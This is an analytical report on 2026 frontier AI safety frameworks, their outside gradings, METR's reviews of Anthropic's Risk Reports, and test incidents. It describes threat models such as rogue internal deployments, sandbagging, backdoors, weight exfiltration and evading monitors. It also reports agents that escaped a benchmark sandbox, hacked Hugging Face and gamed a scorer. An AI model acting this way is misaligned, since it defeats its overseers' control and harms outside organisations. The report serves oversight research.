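Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the AI abilities that could cause them. One such outcome is a fully automated attack that takes over a well-defended company's network. This approach earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark in that category, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, reports that Meta has also made provisions for loss of control, but it found no mechanism for auditing whether Meta follows its framework.

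xAI's framework became less specific between draft and final version. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues note. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card), even though it had promised to share its evaluation results. Its pass mark of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions measures how often a model answers, not how much it knows. METR also leaves xAI off its lists of companies that set conditions for halting development, address full elicitation or specify how often they will test.

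Microsoft appears on all three of those lists. In the SaferAI study, its framework's highest score was for reducing risks (28%) and its lowest was for identifying them (7%), where it tied for last place. There is less outside evidence about Microsoft than about the other large American companies, because neither the Future of Life Institute's index nor METR's inspection covered it.

Chinese developers have mostly not published frameworks. Zhipu, now Z.ai, promised one at Seoul but has not produced it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their country's regulations, and its reviewers called leaving extreme risks to government guidance "complete passivity". The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does some of China's public risk testing. In the 2026 edition of *Frontier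 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory tested recent models for cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and tried ways to reduce these risks. It has less reason to flatter the models than their developers do, but companies do not have to act on its findings.

### Thresholds, internal use and rivals

OpenAI and Google cover similar dangers but define their thresholds differently.

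| Risk | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: critical capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
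| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks, without people | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Is a superhuman AI researcher, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or (a higher level) can replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities at similar cost |
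| Manipulation | None | None | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe what a model can do, whereas Google's describe how much harm would follow. Google's are closer to what matters, because a model that can find flaws in well-protected software is less dangerous if defenders use it first, and a threshold based on harm can account for that. But no test measures expected harm directly, so it is harder for an outsider to show that Google has missed a model crossing one of its thresholds. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up in research is the clearest number in the table, but even applying that requires agreement on what counts as a generation of progress.

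Before the misuse filters are ready, OpenAI and Google both allow employees to use a model that could help novices make weapons. This is reasonable, since the companies vet their staff and outsiders have no access. A model that might act on its own is a harder case. If a model has reached the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking could escape the systems that confine and monitor it. Google requires a review before high-risk internal use if a model has reached a critical level for automated research, and periodic assessments if it has reached the level for stealth. A model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at research would therefore trigger OpenAI's rule, but it would trigger Google's only if it were also good at evading oversight. Anthropic covers internally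 used models in its published risk reports.

To protect against theft, Google recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each threshold. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends a little more than SL2, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. For fully automated research, Google, like Anthropic, recommends SL4 and stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt the standard.

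The clauses on rivals also differ. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model with a filter that stops 80%. OpenAI could lower its own standard to 85%, but only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to prove it.

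Google has no special procedure for this. When it assesses the residual risk of misuse, it can count a rival's weak safeguards as one reason its own release would add little danger. It doesn't have to announce that it has done so or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This makes Google's approach the more permissive of the two and the harder to monitor. However, Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards on automated research and misalignment. This distinction is sensible because a competitor's uncontrolled model does not make Google's easier to control.

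Such clauses rest on the argument Anthropic made for its rewrite, that a careful company achieves little by withholding what a careless one already sells. But if every company measures itself against the others, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that the industry could weaken its safeguards over time in this way. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's, which limits each reduction but does not set a minimum.

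### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% if a framework did not mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally toward the total. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

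| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
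| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Low scores are unsurprising, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, so most developers could improve a lot there by borrowing from their competitors. It would score only 28% on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do this well.

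The frameworks are particularly weak on unfamiliar dangers. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find risks beyond familiar ones such as weapons and hacking, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

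Small gaps between companies mean little. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising three of the 65 from 25% to 50% would add more than a point to a company's total, enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic or Google ahead of Meta. Some scores are also out of date. The study assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, and finished before Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's second framework came out. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

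A larger limitation is that the study grades only written promises. A company that wrote detailed promises and broke them would score well, while one with good internal practices would score badly if its documents were vague. The scores also don't measure whether a promise is any good, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all this, and argue that companies should put such commitments in public documents anyway. That is a fair standard for accountability, but an overall score of 34% or 18% is weak evidence of how safe a company is.

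The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assesses companies on 37 indicators, which include test results, safety incidents and whistleblower protections as well as the companies' frameworks. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

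Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, the institute's term for a company's plans to keep control of much more powerful systems, was a D+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. It recommended that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google clarify who can halt a deployment independently of its executives.

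The institute is not a neutral grader, because it also campaigns on AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it took part in the index's own survey. The panel includes academics such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the president of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Two indicators out of 37 would not normally change a grade much, but readers cannot check how much any one indicator counted, because the panellists choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

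The index's ranking still broadly agrees with SaferAI's, which used a different method. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI well below them. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, which are almost level in the SaferAI study but more than half a grade point apart in the index. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on explicit commitments, because Meta's are firmer in places and Google's rely more on discretion. Their agreement is only modest support for the ranking, though, since both give credit to companies that publish more.

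### METR's inspection of internal AI agents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI as a whole, so it did not have to wait for a product release.

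METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. An agent that is supposed to fix software might, for instance, start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and disguise what they were doing. METR organised its evidence as a detective might:

- Means: were the agents capable of the harmful actions involved?
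- Motive: might they attempt them?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's security and monitoring?

"Motive" means how a model tends to behave, without implying that it has feelings or wishes. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company can argue that it is safe by ruling out any one of them. Until recently, developers could often rule out means because their models were not capable enough. As models improve, that argument fails, and companies have to show that their models are well-behaved or that their defences would stop a model that misbehaved.

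METR tested the internal models and public ones itself, and drew on information from the companies, system cards and other published research. It also used a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which an embedded red team looked for weaknesses. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them. This is a judgement about what could have happened, and it implies that monitoring inside the companies was not yet strong enough to rule out a small rogue deployment. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

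METR had more independence than in its earlier work with the companies, when it had to submit some reports for their approval. This time they could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But the companies kept considerable control over what went into it:

- Any company could leave the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its private information.
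- Companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves.
- METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says nothing missing was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the report. It also admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details, and that it depends on good relationships with them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

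These terms weaken one half of the conclusion more than the other. METR found that a small rogue deployment was plausible even though the companies had good reason to remove evidence that made them look bad, so that finding is fairly secure. The more reassuring finding, that a rogue deployment could not have been made highly robust, depends more on METR having seen all the relevant evidence. The option to leave quietly is also a problem for future rounds, because the company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it, and the public would not know.

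METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its report therefore cannot show whether Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead both rankings, were actually controlling their internal agents better than Google or Meta.

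## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and the outside reviews of it

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report under the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 186-page report, Anthropic argued that the models it had on 15 July posed at most a low risk of catastrophe. That autumn METR reviewed the parts on misalignment and on automated AI research, and agreed with the low rating in both cases. But METR doubted that Anthropic's method would detect a higher risk, and thought the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its own research.

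The most capable models the Risk Report covers are Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 was slightly better overall than Mythos 5, and the company has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rates risks in words rather than numbers. It raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, although it thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

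### From a practice run to METR's objections

Anthropic first wrote this kind of document in 2025, as practice for duties its policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the pilot.

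Anthropic (2025) cut some text from the public version because it could have helped people misuse the models, or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit. Both sets of reviewers saw this text, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the conclusion and found the cuts justified on balance.

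In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in much the same way. Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had withheld from the public and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it warned that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected, and that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the evidence.

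In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and was much less satisfied with it. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

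More basically, METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could completely automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research well before that. A company could then reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than it had planned for, while human researchers were still doing part of the work.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. That absence is decent evidence for a model that the public had been using for three months, but it would be weak evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use, which was true of Anthropic's most capable model by August.

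### The argument about misalignment

The August case starts from a particular threat. An organisation gives a model powerful access to its systems, and the model uses that access to tamper with the systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, which fall into four pairs:

- **Safety research:** the model holds back effort across the board, or sabotages particular projects.
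- **Future models:** it hides backdoors in code, or poisons the data that Anthropic will use to train its successors.
- **Escape from control:** it copies its own weights to outside computers, or keeps a hidden deployment running inside Anthropic.
- **Other organisations:** it undermines research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

Anthropic then divides the risk by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. Known misalignment is behaviour that the company has already seen. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly a product of three things:

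risk = (chance that the models have it) × (harm it would lead to if nothing intervened) × (chance that safeguards fail)

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that the models have it | Harm if nothing intervened | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

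The formula has two further terms, one for harms outside the eight pathways and one for misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model. Anthropic rates both low. Because the ratings are words, the formula does not produce a number, but it shows what each part of the conclusion depends on.

**Known misalignment.** Anthropic concedes that its models misbehave, but argues that the examples so far are concerning but not catastrophic, and that they come from models trying too hard to finish a task, with no sign of a hidden aim. This argument has two gaps. A model that quietly holds back effort is hard to catch, so Anthropic may have seen few examples of this behavior even if it is common. And when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

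**Unknown, pervasive misalignment.** This is the worst case, and Anthropic relies almost entirely on its being very unlikely. It gives four reasons:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, did not turn out to have it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, so an accidental case should be visible too. Anthropic is less sure of this since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.
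- The particular training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 was somewhat unlikely to cause it, because behaviour of this kind should have shown up during training and not only afterwards.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment, which it had tried to make robust to models that recognise tests, did not find it.

Anthropic claims only that each reason alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it combines them to reach "very unlikely". Combining them this way works if the reasons are independent, but most of them share the assumption that a badly misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of it.

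**Covert capabilities.** Anthropic defends that assumption separately, as the first claim in its argument. A model has strong covert capabilities if it can intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it, for instance by planning something harmful without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have such capabilities. If it is right, finding no serious misalignment in the models is good evidence that they have none.

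Some made-up figures show how much the overall risk depends on whether a model has strong covert capabilities. Say there is a 90% chance that it lacks them, and that in this case Anthropic's testing lowers the chance of pervasive misalignment to 1 in 1,000. In the other 10% of cases, the tests prove nothing and the chance stays at 1 in 5. The overall chance is then about 2.1%, of which 2 points come from the cases where the model could hide misalignment. Better evidence about covert capabilities would therefore change the total a lot more than making the tests ten times better, which would barely affect it.

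**Unknown, context-dependent misalignment.** Anthropic uses the same kinds of evidence here, but they are weaker because a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. It therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and it doesn't think its current models are good enough to do that.

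Much of Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards comes from a four-step argument: a model inclined to do harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then respond in time. The monitoring includes automated systems that read records of what models did inside the company. Other measures act beforehand, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and reviews of code changes.

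That chain depends mostly on repetition. If monitors catch only 5% of harmful actions, Anthropic has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 independent attempts. It has only a 5% chance of catching a single attempt, and if all 50 exploit the same blind spot, its chances are hardly better. Anthropic recognises that some harmful actions need to succeed only once, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It treats these separately and argues that its safeguards would probably stop them too.

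For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. This caution is sensible. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. A pervasively misaligned model would therefore have many chances to weaken the defences against it.

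The same Risk Report gives a good reason to be wary of claims about coverage. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, and then lowered its assessment of its past protection against such weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Those filters target misuse and are separate from the monitors in the misalignment argument. But the four-step chain assumes that Anthropic knows which activity it is monitoring, and in this case it was wrong about something similar.

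**Adequacy of the threat model.** Anthropic argues that it has not missed an important pathway mainly on the grounds that it looked hard and found these eight. Anyone would find it difficult to do much better, since nobody can list the dangers they have failed to think of. On deliberate engineering, the company argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to hide in its training process and that few people would have a motive to insert one. The first argument is stronger, because a hostile state could well have a motive.

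Anthropic acknowledges four limitations: its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The second would make test results go out of date quickly, and the other three would make the tests less informative. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument. This may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent, because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

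### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

However, they reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which take up most of the company's argument. They considered the Risk Report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's method would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker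 than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these points. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, readers can learn little from its reassurances. Outsiders are left with METR's judgement that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That may well have been correct in July 2026, but it will eventually stop being true, and how soon depends on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

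### What counts as automated research

Anthropic's other concern about autonomous AI is that automated research could shift power within or between countries, or leave humans unable to keep control. Its policy sets the threshold for AI research at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. METR calls this threshold an early warning, which is fair because crossing it would not by itself mean a catastrophe was close.

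The policy illustrates the doubling with some arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and improves its algorithms so that each unit of computing power achieves 3 times as much. Together these are worth a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

- Normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9 times a year
- Double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times a year

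Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly factor, from 9 to 81, rather than doubling it to 18. The example also shows how demanding the threshold is. AI can write code and suggest ideas much more easily than it can build data centres. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

In the public version of the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

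METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, that corresponds to about a 76-fold increase per year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish them. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

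The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate. But it left out the company's belief that the true figure might already be above the threshold, which was the most important thing for readers to know about an early warning. Anthropic's best task-based tests had also stopped being useful because its models were scoring near the top of them, so the company had less evidence than before for a firm claim either way.

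Anthropic had an incentive to stay below 2, because crossing that threshold brings extra promises about delay and can make an outside review compulsory. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review anyway but did not. There is no evidence that the incentive influenced the wording, but it is the same kind of pressure that Karnofsky described when he defended dropping the promise to pause.

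The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who had criticised the new policy. He had been sceptical of Risk Reports and now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a good deal of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. One example is the eleven-month gap in its filters, and a company that left out such information would have looked better.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

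From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment. They also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let them follow progress inside the company, including models it never released.

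METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked nor got to use the unreleased models, so its conclusions about them rest on Anthropic's records and its staff's statements.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

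The main statistical evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Putting benchmarks on a single scale also requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. METR tried other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. It got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

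Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. However, the scores of the newest unreleased models fit a sustained rise better than a single jump. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, so this index will probably become less useful as the question becomes more important.

Other figures measure different things. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more each Anthropic researcher was producing, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about code quality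 is a large one, since AI tends to make long code easy to produce.

| What the figure measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times |
| Output per researcher, inferred from merged code | More than 2 times |
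| Anthropic staff's own sense of how much faster they work | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal polls on Slack in October, in which staff voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model helped them. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if people finish their own tasks 12 times faster, they still have to wait for training runs, and many of their quick experiments will produce nothing useful.

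The interviews help explain how AI might speed up research without doing it alone. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a share it calls substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

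The 80% matters for the threshold because in August Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. METR's central figures therefore put the company slightly below a factor of 2, with a margin of error that extends well above it. The figure is likely to rise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

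News coverage left out many of these qualifications. The news agency AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower: it applies to tasks that testers can specify and grade, and METR is unsure how well those gains carry over to open-ended work.

### What Anthropic removed, and who can check

Readers cannot verify most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

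Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Publishing details of which methods had worked would help its competitors do AI research faster, which would be counterproductive if the worry is that this research is going too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell how many of them safety alone would have justified. More disclosure might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

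METR had stronger formal rights in its November assessment than in its October review of the misalignment section. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. In November, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The public still saw more of the reasoning in October, because METR had learned much more by November and Anthropic therefore had much more to remove.

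Anthropic's announcement *An update on independent evaluators* describes a higher level of access for outside reviewers. The October reviewers had begun work before the announcement and did not have that access. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews to have different terms. Better access would address METR's complaint about reviewing a risk argument using only the company's own document. The public would benefit less unless reviewers could also publish more of what they see.

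Some threats to METR's independence are ordinary. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, and METR disclosed the matter. These precautions are reasonable in a small field where the same few people are qualified to build frontier models and to inspect them.

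METR's dependence on access is harder to fix. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. As with its four-company pilot, this dependence makes METR's unwelcome findings easier to trust than its reassuring ones.

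### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Alongside the assessment, METR separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from its current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic could therefore do so without withdrawing its August statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

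Including expected speed-ups is sensible, because a company that waits until it can measure a doubling will learn about it late. But the declaration came almost four months after the date by which METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold, and three months after Anthropic had privately called this plausible. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made about as much progress in those four months as it would previously have made in eight.

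## The 2026 safety tests that broke into other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident, although the most serious attacks in that case failed. Testers usually switch off the filters that would stop a model from hacking, so only the test environment and the model's own training can keep it from attacking real targets.

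### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum ability, which would help it decide what protections to apply before a release.

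Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

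Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

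The attack did not improve the agents' scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI's version of it did not check how the flags were obtained.

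### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop this earlier.

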